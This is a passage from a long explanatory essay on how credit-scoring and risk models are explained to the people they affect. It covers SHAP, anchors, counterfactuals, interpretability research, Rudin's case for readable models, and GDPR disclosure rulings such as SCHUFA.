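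With two features, there are only two orders. If low income joins first, the applicant's score falls from 0.70 to 0.60, and the missed payment then takes it to 0.40. If the missed payment joins first, her score falls to 0.65, and low income takes it to 0.40. The attributions are the averages:

low income = ½ × (−0.10) + ½ × (−0.25) = −0.175

missed payment = ½ × (−0.05) + ½ × (−0.20) = −0.125

They add up to −0.30, the whole gap between 0.70 and 0.40. Half of that gap comes from the combination of the two problems, and SHAP splits this half equally between them.

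Lundberg and Lee justify this rule by showing that, among methods that assign each feature a number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values have three properties. Local accuracy means that the baseline and the attributions add up exactly to the person's score. Missingness means that a feature absent from the case gets zero. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other features are, its attribution does not fall.

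LIME's usual weights do not guarantee the first or the third property. With the quarter weights above, its linear model would put the applicant at about 0.406 instead of 0.40. Lundberg and Lee found different weights, known as Kernel SHAP, with which the same kind of fitting produces Shapley values.

The baseline matters as much as the formula. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP multiplies a feature's weight by the difference between the person's value and the average, whereas Kim and Routledge multiplied the weight by the value itself. In the logistic loan model from the first section, where higher numbers mean a greater risk of default, their formula gave an income of 30,000 an impact of −0.9, which seemed to help the applicant. If the average income among borrowers is 50,000, SHAP gives −0.03 × (30 − 50) = +0.6, so the same income counts against her. Both numbers are correct,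 but only the SHAP value compares her with other borrowers.

Exact Shapley values take a lot of computation because 20 features have more than a million subsets. Kernel SHAP estimates the values from a sample of subsets and works on any model. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) also describes Tree SHAP, an efficient version for tree-based models.

### Anchors: what was enough to settle it

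An anchor is a short rule that identifies facts sufficient for the decision, so changes to the rest of the file almost never affect the outcome. For the refused applicant, the anchor is "if income is low, refuse", which holds whether or not she missed a payment. "If there is a missed payment, refuse" is not an anchor, because someone with a normal income and a missed payment gets the loan.

Ribeiro and colleagues define anchors through two quantities. Precision is the share of variations satisfying the rule that get the same decision as the original case:

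precision(A) = P( f(z) = f(x) | z satisfies A )

A is the rule, x is the case and z is a random variation of x. Precision must reach a threshold, which was 95% in the experiments. Coverage is the share of all variations to which the rule applies. Among rules that meet the precision threshold, the method prefers the one with the widest coverage.

There are far too many possible rules to check them all, so the search starts with an empty rule, tries adding each available condition, keeps the most promising one and repeats until the rule is precise enough. It estimates precision by running variations of the input through the model, and saves effort by using most of them to test the leading candidates.

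The 2018 paper applied the method to a model of 400 boosted trees that predicted whether loans on the website Lending Club would go bad. One anchor was a credit score of 649 or below, which was enough for the model to predict a bad loan. For scores from 649 to 699, the anchor for a good loan also included a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. A similar model predicted whether people released from prison would be re-arrested, and one of its anchors included being male and black. Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail.

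The main advantage of anchors over LIME is that people can tell when a rule applies to somebody else. From a LIME explanation of the sentence "This movie is not bad", a reader might conclude that the model treats "not" as a positive word in general. The anchor is the pair "not" and "bad", so it applies only to sentences that contain both words. In a user study, people given anchors predicted a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than people given linear explanations or none. The drawback is that an anchor for a refusal describes the conditions that keep a person from being accepted, but not the changes that would get her accepted. Anchors for borderline cases may also be long.

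### Counterfactuals: what would have changed the decision

The counterfactual explanation for the refused applicant is that with a normal income she would have scored 0.65, and the lender would have approved her. Removing the missed payment alone would have raised her score only to 0.60, still too low for approval. Yet SHAP attributes −0.125 of her −0.30 shortfall against the reference applicant, or 42%, to the missed payment. If she read only the attributions, she might spend months getting the missed payment off her record and then be refused again.

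*Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems* (Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han, 2020) shows that a feature can carry a large weight in a prediction without affecting the decision. The paper defines a counterfactual explanation as a set of inputs that would change the decision if changed, and that includes no unnecessary inputs. For this applicant, income alone is such a set, but income together with the missed payment is not, because changing income is enough.

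Attributions explain the applicant's score, which the counterfactual leaves out. If the lender raised its threshold to 0.68, the counterfactual would change, because she would need both a normal income and a clean record. Her attributions would stay the same, because they don't depend on the threshold.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, turned this kind of statement into something a computer can search for. Where training adjusts a model's weights to fit the data, they keep the weights fixed and adjust the person's features instead, looking for the x′ that solves

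arg min<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real person, x′ is the altered version and y′ is the output she wants. The first term penalises an x′ whose output misses y′, and the second, d, penalises distance from x. The search begins with a small λ and raises it until the output is close enough to y′. Starting from several random points can produce different counterfactuals.

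For the distance, they suggest

d(x, x′) = Σ<sub>k</sub> |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

MAD<sub>k</sub> is the median absolute deviation of feature k, a measure of how much it typically varies from person to person. Dividing by it makes pounds of income comparable with months of employment. Adding up absolute differences rather than squares favours solutions that change only a few features, which keeps the explanation short.

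The choice of distance affects which advice a person receives. The applicant in the logistic example had two routes to approval: paying off all her credit or raising her income from 30,000 to 75,000. Suppose the typical deviation is 0.2 for the share of credit in use and 15,000 for income. Paying off her credit is then a distance of 0.9 / 0.2 = 4.5 and raising her income is 45,000 / 15,000 = 3, so the method reports the income change. If the typical deviation in income were 7,500, raising her income would be a distance of 6, and the method would report the credit change. Neither calculation reflects which change she could manage. Wachter and colleagues recognise this, and recommend giving people several counterfactuals and choosing a distance that suits the setting.

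They tested the method on data about American law students, using a small neural network that predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. The first results included impossible values, such as a race of 0.3 on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant black. Forcing the race variable to be either 0 or 1 fixed this. One white student's counterfactual was an exam score of 34.0. A black student whom the network expected to do worse than average would have received an average prediction if the student had been white with an exam score of 33.5. This is useless as advice, but it is good evidence that the network treated the student differently because of race.

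### Why a deployer might agree to give them

Wachter and colleagues wanted an explanation that the public could use and that firms would have little reason to resist. The alternative is to explain a system's internal logic, but the networks of their day already had more than ten million adjustable numbers, while human working memory holds about seven items. They doubt that the logic of such a network can be explained in a way ordinary people could understand. A law that required such an explanation of internal logic could in effect ban many standard methods.

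Counterfactuals avoid this difficulty by describing how a decision depends on facts about the person, not how the model works inside. The argument for them has three parts:

- They are cheap, because the search uses the same optimisation tools that developers already use to train models. Researchers had also spent years looking for small changes that fool image classifiers, which is nearly the same problem.
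- They protect trade secrets, because each one reveals only a few of the ways in which the output depends on the inputs. For the same reason, they give people less help in gaming the system and are less likely to expose other people's data.
- They are easy to grasp. "If your income had been £45,000, you would have been offered a loan" requires no statistics. Huang and Grote add that, according to psychological research, children learn to reason about how past events could have gone differently between the ages of about five and twelve.

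Wachter and colleagues also think counterfactuals are more useful to applicants than local approximations such as LIME. They compare the problem to directing a driver who wants to go north. Pointing north is enough for a short trip, but on a longer one the road may double back. Similarly, a linear explanation that is accurate for small changes can be badly wrong about a large pay rise. A counterfactual describes specific circumstances in which the model would accept the applicant.

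They would provide these explanations after both favourable and unfavourable decisions, whether or not a human took part in the decision. They also suggest that a lender could promise in a contract to approve anyone who meets the stated condition within a set period, which would make the advice much more valuable. Without such a promise, an applicant may earn the required income and then find that the lender has replaced its model.

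The case is persuasive for recourse, since an applicant can act on a counterfactual without understanding the model. But the three advantages are less secure than they look. The efficient search relies on models whose outputs change smoothly with their inputs, as those of neural networks do, whereas the outputs of the trees that dominate credit scoring change in jumps and require other search techniques. The trade-secret argument depends on a reasonable limit on the number of counterfactuals, but applicants benefit from having several to choose from, and each additional one reveals a little more of the model.

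Wachter and colleagues acknowledge further limits. Changing jobs to earn more may alter other features, such as time with the current employer, and so invalidate the prediction. A counterfactual that does not change race does not prove that race was irrelevant to the decision. To find systematic bias, an investigator needs statistics on many decisions. Wachter and colleagues also accept that counterfactuals may not be enough where people need to know the rationale for a decision or how the system works.

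### What deployers use now

The papers that introduced these four methods date from 2016 to 2018, and the methods are still in use. In the Bank of England's 2024 survey, 81% of the firms that used AI also used some explanation technique. Feature importance, a general ranking of features, was the most common at 72%, followed by SHAP at 64%. More than half of the firms used three or more techniques.

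SHAP is also prominent in more recent accounts of finance. *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* reports that credit-scoring researchers mostly study SHAP and LIME. According to *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026), institutions have widely adopted SHAP for credit risk and for detecting money laundering, while LIME has been used in prototypes. Some institutions now use language models to turn SHAP values into prose for call-centre staff and compliance officers, which risks producing explanations that are plausible but wrong.

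SHAP and LIME are also popular outside finance. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports interviews with 15 experts who build or study language software. Eight had used SHAP-based methods and seven had used LIME, but only four of the 15 said the methods they used met their goals.

Anchors and counterfactuals are easier to find in research than in accounts of what firms do. In *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) reviewed 30 recent surveys covering more than 100 techniques, 91% of which appeared in fewer than ten surveys. The few that appeared more often included LIME, SHAP, anchors and DiCE, a counterfactual method that searches for several different changes at once. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes anchors as a widely used baseline for comparing other methods,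 and *MAnchors* (2025) tries to speed them up by reusing rules from earlier cases. Huang and Grote call counterfactuals the standard approach in machine-learning research on helping affected people.

Even critics accept that these techniques are common. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) dispute how much local after-the-fact explanations reveal about complex models, but they call these methods the most prominent way to get an explanation.

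None of this shows that applicants receive the results. The survey and the interviews record what firms and specialists use, and a bank can compute SHAP values for every loan without showing them to customers. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* assigns SHAP summaries of a whole model to auditors, and SHAP attributions for single cases to whoever rules on a disputed decision. The counterfactual, which Wachter and colleagues designed for affected people, is not the most widely adopted method in finance.

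### Reading a network's internals

LIME, Kernel SHAP, anchors and counterfactuals can all explain a model without looking inside it, by changing its inputs and recording its outputs. Some researchers study the model's internals instead. A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of numbers called activations, and they try to work out what these activations represent.

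One approach tests for a concept that a person has chosen. Been Kim and colleagues introduced the best-known version in 2018. The tester collects examples of the concept, such as pictures of stripes, and random examples that lack it. She runs both sets through the network, records the activations at one layer and finds the direction that best separates the two groups. She then checks whether moving the activations of other cases slightly in that direction raises or lowers the output. If a small move towards "stripes" raises the network's score for "zebra", the concept affects that output.

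*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that such tests can detect a proxy for caste in a model whose data contain no caste label. This addresses the problem, described in the first section, of models reconstructing a characteristic their developers deleted. The tester still has to suspect that the model uses the concept and find good examples of it.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a more ambitious approach, try to reconstruct the computation itself. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small network that had learned to add numbers that wrap around after reaching a maximum, as hours do on a clock. They found that it represented numbers as angles and added them by rotation. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced part of how a language model completed a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They broke its activations down into components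 that each responded to something recognisable, mapped which components influenced which, and found that one for Texas was an intermediate step towards the answer, Austin. When they replaced it with the component for California, the model answered Sacramento. Such experiments test an explanation by intervening in the mechanism, which cannot be done by changing inputs alone.

The work closest to the affected person concerns hiring. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks found that language models choosing candidates for interview favoured some races and one sex once the prompts included realistic details about the employer. They located the directions in the models' activations that tracked race and sex and neutralised them. This removed most of the difference, and candidates would benefit from the correction without knowing about it.

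For now, a refused applicant can do almost nothing with this research herself, because it requires access to the model's internals, which she does not have, and its results make sense mainly to specialists. A map of active components would help her little more than Vaassen's list of nodes that had fired. In lending, there is often no network to examine, since gradient boosting was about three times as common in the Bank of England's survey as the transformer networks that language models use. The people who can use these methods are developers and auditors with full access to a network, and their findings can help applicants only if somebody then corrects the system.

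## The case for using only models that people can read

All the methods in the previous section start from a model that nobody can follow. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that deployers should not use such models for high-stakes decisions. She wants them to use readable models, which need no separate explanation because a person can follow the whole calculation.

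Rudin sees an after-the-fact explanation as a second model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation would make the original unnecessary. An imitation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong about one case in ten, and users can't tell which. Even an imitation that matches the original's outputs may use different features. Rudin's example is a linear model that the news organisation ProPublica built of COMPAS, a secret risk-scoring tool. The linear model depended on race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on it too. But race is correlated with age and criminal history in these data, so an imitation can use race even if COMPAS does not.

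This objection is strong against LIME and simple stand-ins for a whole model, but weaker against counterfactuals, which don't imitate the model and can be exactly true of it. Rudin complains that the smallest change may differ from one person to another, and that counterfactuals don't help staff combine a score with facts outside the database. COMPAS, for instance, ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to allow for that themselves, but Rudin suspects many don't know it.

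Complicated models also make clerical mistakes more likely. COMPAS needs more than 130 answers about each person. If clerks mistype 1% of answers, about 73% of forms will contain at least one mistake.

### How readable models work

A scoring system is a short list of questions with points attached. Rudin gives one that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years:

| Question | Points |
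|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests? | +1 |
| Prior arrests above a second, higher threshold? | +1 |
| Any prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance? | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 on release? | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over on release? | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

A man of 22 whose only prior arrest was for breaking a local ordinance gets one point for that arrest and one for his age. His total is 2, which means a risk of 73.1%. At 30 he would have scored 1, a risk of 50%. Because he can work this out himself, he knows to check whether the arrest on file is really his, and he can object to how much his youth counts against him. But he can't change his age or a past arrest, so a readable model does not guarantee recourse.

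The card looks like something a probation officer might have made up, but an algorithm chose the questions and the points. It is a logistic regression, like the loan model in the first section, in which the log-odds are the total minus one. The algorithm allows only whole-number points and penalises every extra line. For models made of rules, Rudin writes the same idea as

min<sub>f ∈ F</sub> [ (1/n) Σ<sub>i</sub> 1(f misclassifies person i) + λ × size(f) ]

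F is the family of models being considered, n is the number of people in the data, and size(f) counts the model's rules or leaves. λ sets the penalty for each rule or leaf. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point.

Finding the best model is hard because there are far too many candidates to try. Older algorithms add one condition at a time and may end up with 200 conditions where five would do. CORELS, an algorithm for rule lists, uses theorems to rule out most candidates without examining them. On data from Broward County, Florida, it took less than a minute to find this list, which predicts arrest within two years:

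1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict arrest.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

Rudin reports that this list is about as accurate as COMPAS on the same county's data. The list predicts no arrest for the 22-year-old whom the scoring card rated at 73.1%. The list and the card cover different periods, so they need not agree, but the court's choice between them could affect his case.

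A decision tree is a series of questions, each depending on the last answer, that ends in a decision, called a leaf. An optimal sparse tree is a solution to the problem above, balancing the number of errors against the number of leaves.

An additive model draws one curve per feature, reads a number off each curve and adds the numbers up. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, gives the general form, including terms for pairs of features:

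g(y) = β<sub>0</sub> + Σ<sub>i</sub> f<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>) + Σ<sub>i<j</sub> f<sub>ij</sub>(x<sub>i</sub>, x<sub>j</sub>)

Here y is the prediction, g converts it to a scale on which the parts add up (log-odds, for a yes-or-no outcome), β<sub>0</sub> is a starting value, and each f<sub>i</sub> is a curve. A curve, unlike a straight line, can show the risk of reoffending falling with age and then leveling off.

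The refused applicant in the previous section shows what the pair terms do. Her score starts at 0.70 and loses 0.10 for low income, 0.05 for the missed payment, and another 0.15 for having both, which leaves 0.40. SHAP split that 0.15 between the two features, whereas an additive model with one pair term lists it separately. The best-known model of this kind, the Explainable Boosting Machine (EBM), builds its curves from boosted trees.

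### Many models fit the same data

Why should a readable model exist that predicts as well as a complex one? Rudin's answer starts from an observation by the statistician Leo Breiman, who noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which people give conflicting accounts of a murder. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is within some small margin ε of the best:

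R(ε) = { f ∈ F : error(f) ≤ error(best) + ε }

Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, show that models with similar accuracy can use the same data quite differently. They trained seven types of model on loan data that the credit-scoring company FICO released for a 2018 competition, and accuracy ranged only from 69.7% to 73.8%. Scrambling the values for how much revolving credit people were using increased the loss of a logistic regression by 23%, but made no difference to the loss of a two-layer additive model.

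The argument from many good models to a readable one has four steps:

1. Outcomes such as loan default are noisy. People with identical files behave differently, partly for reasons that no file records.
2. A very flexible model fits the accidents in its training data and does worse on new people, so analysts switch to a simpler family of models.
3. In the simpler family, a larger share of the models do about equally well. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, show how noise leads to this result through the way practitioners train models.
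4. If every complicated model has a still simpler one close to it, a large Rashomon set will contain simple models too.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) calls a large Rashomon set, meaning a large set of models with nearly equal accuracy, a "certificate of existence" for a simpler accurate model, under suitable assumptions. The most important assumption is that simpler models can approximate more complex ones. This is plausible for trees, because shallow trees can approximate deeper ones. But "simpler" is only relative here. A tree with 300 leaves is simpler than one with 3,000, but may still be too large for a person to read.

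Rudin and colleagues add that copying an existing model is harder than replacing it. The copy has to reproduce all the original's quirks, while a new model only has to predict noisy outcomes about as well. This is how Rudin can be pessimistic about explanations and optimistic about readable models. (Günther and colleagues prove something in the same spirit, that common after-the-fact methods are informative only about models that are already simple.)

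The Rashomon effect has a drawback for people whose result depends on which model the deployer picked, a problem known as predictive multiplicity. Two models that are each 72% accurate could disagree about anywhere from none of the applicants, if they make all the same mistakes, to 56% of them, if each is wrong about a different 28%. A lender can't tell from accuracy alone where its own models fall in that range. Rudin and colleagues cite research in which changing only the random seed, the arbitrary number used to start training, could greatly alter how the final model behaved.

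One good model may refuse an applicant whom another would accept, which gives her a possible ground for challenging the decision. Choosing a readable model doesn't solve this, since there can be many good readable models too. One algorithm found 1,365 near-best sparse decision trees for the COMPAS data. But a lender with such a list could count how many of the trees would refuse her, and could pick one that treats groups more equally with almost no loss of accuracy. This is much harder with neural networks, because nobody can list all the good ones.

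### What readability costs in accuracy

The dispute about accuracy is older than explainable AI. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, recalls that Breiman thought accurate models generally had to be complex. Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO), told Breiman that a scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed this as an exception.

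Three publications from 2026 test this on a larger scale. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues trained ten models to identify which of 442,067 people in a US health survey had had a heart attack (*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, 2026). Krishnamoorthy compared six models on datasets that included 24 real ones from fields such as credit, health and marketing (*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, 2026). *TabAbax* (2026) includes a November 2026 leaderboard of 99 methods on the 51 datasets of TabArena, a public benchmark.

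The table adds the FICO results. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random person who had the outcome above a random person who did not, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The TabArena figure is how much lower the best method's error was than the model's on each dataset, on average, so a smaller number is better.

| Data | Measure | Readable | Opaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO loans | AUC | Two-layer additive model 0.806 | Neural network 0.792, boosted trees 0.789 |
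| Health survey | AUC | EBM 0.843 | Boosted trees (CatBoost) 0.844, neural network 0.843 |
| 24 real datasets | Mean AUC | EBM 0.908, short rule set (RuleFit) 0.900 | Boosted trees (LightGBM) 0.909 |
| TabArena | Gap to the best method | EBM 20.6%, linear model 33.8% | Boosted trees (LightGBM) 17.1%, Kumo-Tabular 4.4% |

The first three rows support Rudin, although the additive model in the first came from her own group. The TabArena results show a loss in performance from using a readable model. EBM is only a little behind boosted trees there, but well behind the leader, Kumo-Tabular, which is a tabular foundation model, a type of large network that can predict from a new table without separate training on it. *TabPFN Through The Looking Glass* (2026) calls the way such models process data opaque. These models are also improving quickly. On the original *TabArena* (2025) leaderboard, EBM's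 gap to the best method was 14.4%.

The health survey included two foundation models and EBM matched both, but they were older models that rank close to EBM on TabArena, so the result is little evidence of how EBM compares with the newest ones. A lender also cannot infer from an average over 51 varied datasets how much accuracy it would lose on its own loans, where noise may leave little for a better model to find. On the present evidence, readable models lose little or no accuracy compared with the boosted trees that lenders use, but each lender would have to run the comparison with foundation models itself.

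The type of readable model matters as well. In *XNNTab* (2025), logistic regression trailed boosted trees on all seven datasets, by between 0.015 and 0.616 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. Ordinary decision trees trailed by 0.015 to 0.190. Rudin thinks Breiman saw a conflict between accuracy and simplicity because he considered only models like these, linear models and unoptimised trees. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) found no readable method that was consistently best at classification, so a deployer that tries only one logistic regression has not tested Rudin's claim. The paper also found that methods that explicitly optimise for sparsity take much longer to train.

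### Thousands of entries

EBM does best of the readable models in these comparisons, but it may still be hard to read. On Krishnamoorthy's 24 real datasets, the average EBM contained 2,278 table entries, while XGBoost, a version of boosted trees, had 1,674 leaves. Koike says the fitted curves and contour maps are often too jagged for practitioners to check against what they know. He replaces them with at most 15 smooth hills or valleys, each covering two features. In predicting bicycle rentals, his model had a typical error of 66, compared with 49 for an EBM with unrestricted pair terms and 100 for one without pair terms.

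Simplifying an additive model until it fits on a card does seem to reduce accuracy, though often only slightly. RuleFit averaged 133 rules and terms on the 24 datasets and lost less than 0.01 of AUC. On the FICO data, a tree with seven leaves was about as accurate as the black boxes. How much a model's size matters depends on the reader. An applicant needs only her own value on each curve and can check the sum even if the whole model has thousands of entries, whereas an auditor has to read all of it.

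The health survey suggests that a readable model can help an auditor see where a gap in detection rates comes from, but isn't necessary for closing it. At a single threshold, the EBM detected 75.4% of the women who had had heart attacks and 89.0% of the men. Deleting every term that involved sex still left a gap of about four percentage points, because other features partly acted as proxies for sex. Also adjusting the starting value for each sex reduced the gap to about one point. Using separate thresholds for men and women worked equally well, and that method also works on boosted trees.

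### Images, text and agents

The argument from noise does not apply to every task. As Rudin points out, a picture of a chair always contains a chair, so image labels are not noisy in the way loan defaults are. She accepts that complex neural networks dominate work on images and language.

To make image models readable, Rudin's group built a network that compares parts of a new picture, such as a bird's head or throat, with parts of training pictures and adds up the similarities to reach its answer. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on. A viewer can see which parts the network matched and how much each match counted. But the network also learns its own measure of similarity, so the viewer may not know why it rates two throats as similar. Rudin and colleagues would allow black boxes where there is no practical way to build a readable model, where nobody needs a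 reason, or where the model is 100% accurate.

Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, objects that "One cannot replace an LLM with a decision tree", and that in many fields deployers no longer have the choice Rudin described. He suggests having the language model read the documents and a separate system make the decision. For a benefit claim, the language model would extract facts such as income and residency. A Bayesian network, a diagram of variables with stated probabilities linking them, would then work out eligibility and send contradictory facts back to be checked again. A claimant could dispute a particular link in the diagram.

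This would let people read the rule, but not see how the language model interpreted the text. If the model misreads a letter and the error contradicts nothing else, the network will reason correctly from a false fact. Leonelli himself calls the translation from language to variables unsolved. An agent that chooses its own steps across many documents and programs is even harder to reduce to a model that fits on a card, so Rudin's rule would in practice keep such agents out of high-stakes decisions.

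### Secrecy and profit

A company can keep a readable model secret. Rudin notes that COMPAS is not a machine-learning model, and that its documentation suggests people could understand the model if the company published it. CrimSAFE, the tenant filter in the Arroyo case, was also simple.

Companies have good reason to keep readable models hidden, because a firm that charges for each prediction cannot easily charge for three rules that anyone can copy. Rudin observes that the firm also doesn't suffer from its mistakes, while a prisoner may serve extra years because of a typing error. She suggests paying developers a lump sum for a readable model and then releasing it to the public.

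Firms also argue that secrecy stops people from gaming the score. Rudin replies that if a score measures the right things, people can raise it only by genuinely improving. That is true of features that help cause the outcome, such as debt, but not of features that only help predict it, such as membership in the debate club that Vaassen's students would join for the credit. Rudin says that past crimes also help predict future ones without causing them, but nobody can game a record of past arrests.

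Cynthia Rudin doubts that firms will change without legislation and offers two proposals. The stronger would forbid a black box in certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable model exists. The weaker would require anyone introducing a black box to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) describes a version of the ban that would require the deployer to prove that no readable model comes close in accuracy.

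Proving that no good readable model exists is almost impossible, since failing to find one doesn't show that there isn't one. The ban would therefore exclude nearly all black boxes from these decisions, including any that really are more accurate. Rudin concedes that applying her stronger proposal too broadly could drive companies away from useful work. The reporting duty is easier to defend, because it would show how much accuracy is lost in each case by using a readable model. But the firm would choose which readable methods to try and how much effort to put into them, and it would profit if they did badly, so somebody outside the firm would have to be able to repeat the comparison.

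## The case for disclosure duties and regulators

A readable model does not help an applicant if its owner keeps it secret. Lawyers who favour disclosure duties think much of the opacity people face comes from such secrecy. They argue that firms and agencies keep their systems secret because they benefit from it, and will stop only if the law makes them. Frank Pasquale, an American legal scholar, popularised this view in *The Black Box Society* (2015).

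Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, put the case in economic terms. An agent acts on behalf of someone else, the principal, and the arrangement goes wrong when the agent has interests of its own and the principal can't see what it is doing. They regard government deployers, and to varying degrees private ones, as agents of the public. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

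1. Those who build and use a system choose what it aims for, what data it learns from and which mistakes to tolerate.
2. Their interests differ from the public's, so some of these choices will serve them at the public's expense.
3. Secrecy stops the public from finding out which.
4. A deployer with something to hide will give the same reasons for secrecy as an honest one, namely trade secrets and the danger that people will game the system.
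5. So deployers should not be the ones who decide what to disclose.

The invented lender from the first section shows how step 2 can happen without bad intent. Its threshold, G / (G + L), weighed only its own losses, G from refusing a good customer and L from a default. If a wrongful refusal also costs the applicant H, the threshold that minimises the total harm is

(G + H) / (G + H + L)

With G = 1 and L = 9, the lender's own threshold is 10%. If H = 8, the better threshold is 50%, and the applicant with a 30% chance of default gets her loan. Defaults also hurt borrowers, and counting that harm would lower the 50% threshold. The applicant can't object to the lender's threshold because she has never seen it.

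Cofone and Strandburg would begin with disclosure of the error profile, which records how often a system wrongly refuses or wrongly approves people and how those errors fall on different groups. This disclosure is fairly harmless because it reveals nothing about how the model works. If one kind of error is far more common than the other, or the groups differ sharply, the law would presume that the deployer owes further disclosure unless it can justify the pattern. In lending, the profile may lack the errors that hurt applicants, because a lender sees which borrowers default but rarely learns which refused applicants would have repaid.

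Secrecy can also shield a deployer from existing laws. In a study for the Council of Europe, *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) points out that people who don't know why a system decided against them can hardly tell whether it discriminated. The European Commission's introductory page, *AI Act*, justifies the EU's law on AI partly for the same reason.

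### What European data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, places disclosure duties on controllers, the organisations that decide why and how to use personal data. Controllers must inform people unprompted, under Article 13 when they collect data from the person and under Article 14 when they obtain it elsewhere. Under Article 15, they must also provide information when a person requests it. All three articles cover the existence of automated decision-making, "meaningful information about the logic involved", and the significance and likely consequences for the person.

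Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the controller must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises such decisions must include suitable safeguards.

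The GDPR mentions an explanation of an individual decision only in recital 71, not in these articles. The recital is part of the preamble, which guides interpretation but is not binding. In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that the GDPR therefore gave people no right to such an explanation, only to general information about how a system works. The dispute over this right lasted until 2025.

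The word "solely" in Article 22 caused a second difficulty. The duty to describe the logic is certain only for decisions that fall under that article. If one company calculates a score and another looks at it before deciding, each can say that the duty belongs to the other.

### When the score is the decision

This happened to a German woman whom the court papers call OQ. A lender refused her a loan after receiving a negative report from SCHUFA, a private credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay. She asked SCHUFA to tell her what data it held on her and to erase entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but refused to disclose the factors or their weights, saying they were trade secrets. It added that its clients made the decisions. The data protection authority for the state of Hesse sided with SCHUFA.

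The administrative court in Wiesbaden, which heard her appeal, saw a gap in the law. If the lender alone made the decision, SCHUFA did not have to explain the logic behind its score, and the lender could not explain it because it didn't know that logic. The judges asked the EU's Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself count as the decision.

In its SCHUFA ruling, the CJEU (2023) held that a credit score falls under Article 22 if the third party that receives it "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Article 22 applies to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include the result of a credit calculation, and no one disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was automated. As for the effects, the court found that too low a score led the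 bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases" (quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*).

The ruling makes SCHUFA responsible for explaining the part of the process that only it understands. It also requires the scoring itself to fall under one of the three exceptions. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether German law provided one, because the relevant provision regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

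By contrast, the screening firm CoreLogic escaped liability in the Arroyo case in the United States because the landlord had made the decision, which is much the same defence that SCHUFA tried. The two courts applied different laws to different claims, but under the European approach CoreLogic's position would depend on how heavily the landlord relied on its result. That test still leaves room for argument, because a lender that treats the score as one consideration among several may not draw on it strongly, in which case the score is not a decision under Article 22.

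### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The second ruling settled what a person can demand once Article 22 applies. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer known as CK a contract worth ten euros a month because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. The firm sent her a score and said it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". This information indicated that her credit was very good, so it could not explain the refusal.

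In October 2019 an Austrian court held that Dun & Bradstreet had broken the law, and its decision became final. The firm supplied nothing more, but when CK tried to have the decision enforced, Vienna's city authorities said the firm had already done enough. A Vienna court then asked an expert what the firm would have to disclose. The expert listed, at a minimum, the data used about CK, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. The expert added that the firm should also list the scores it had produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

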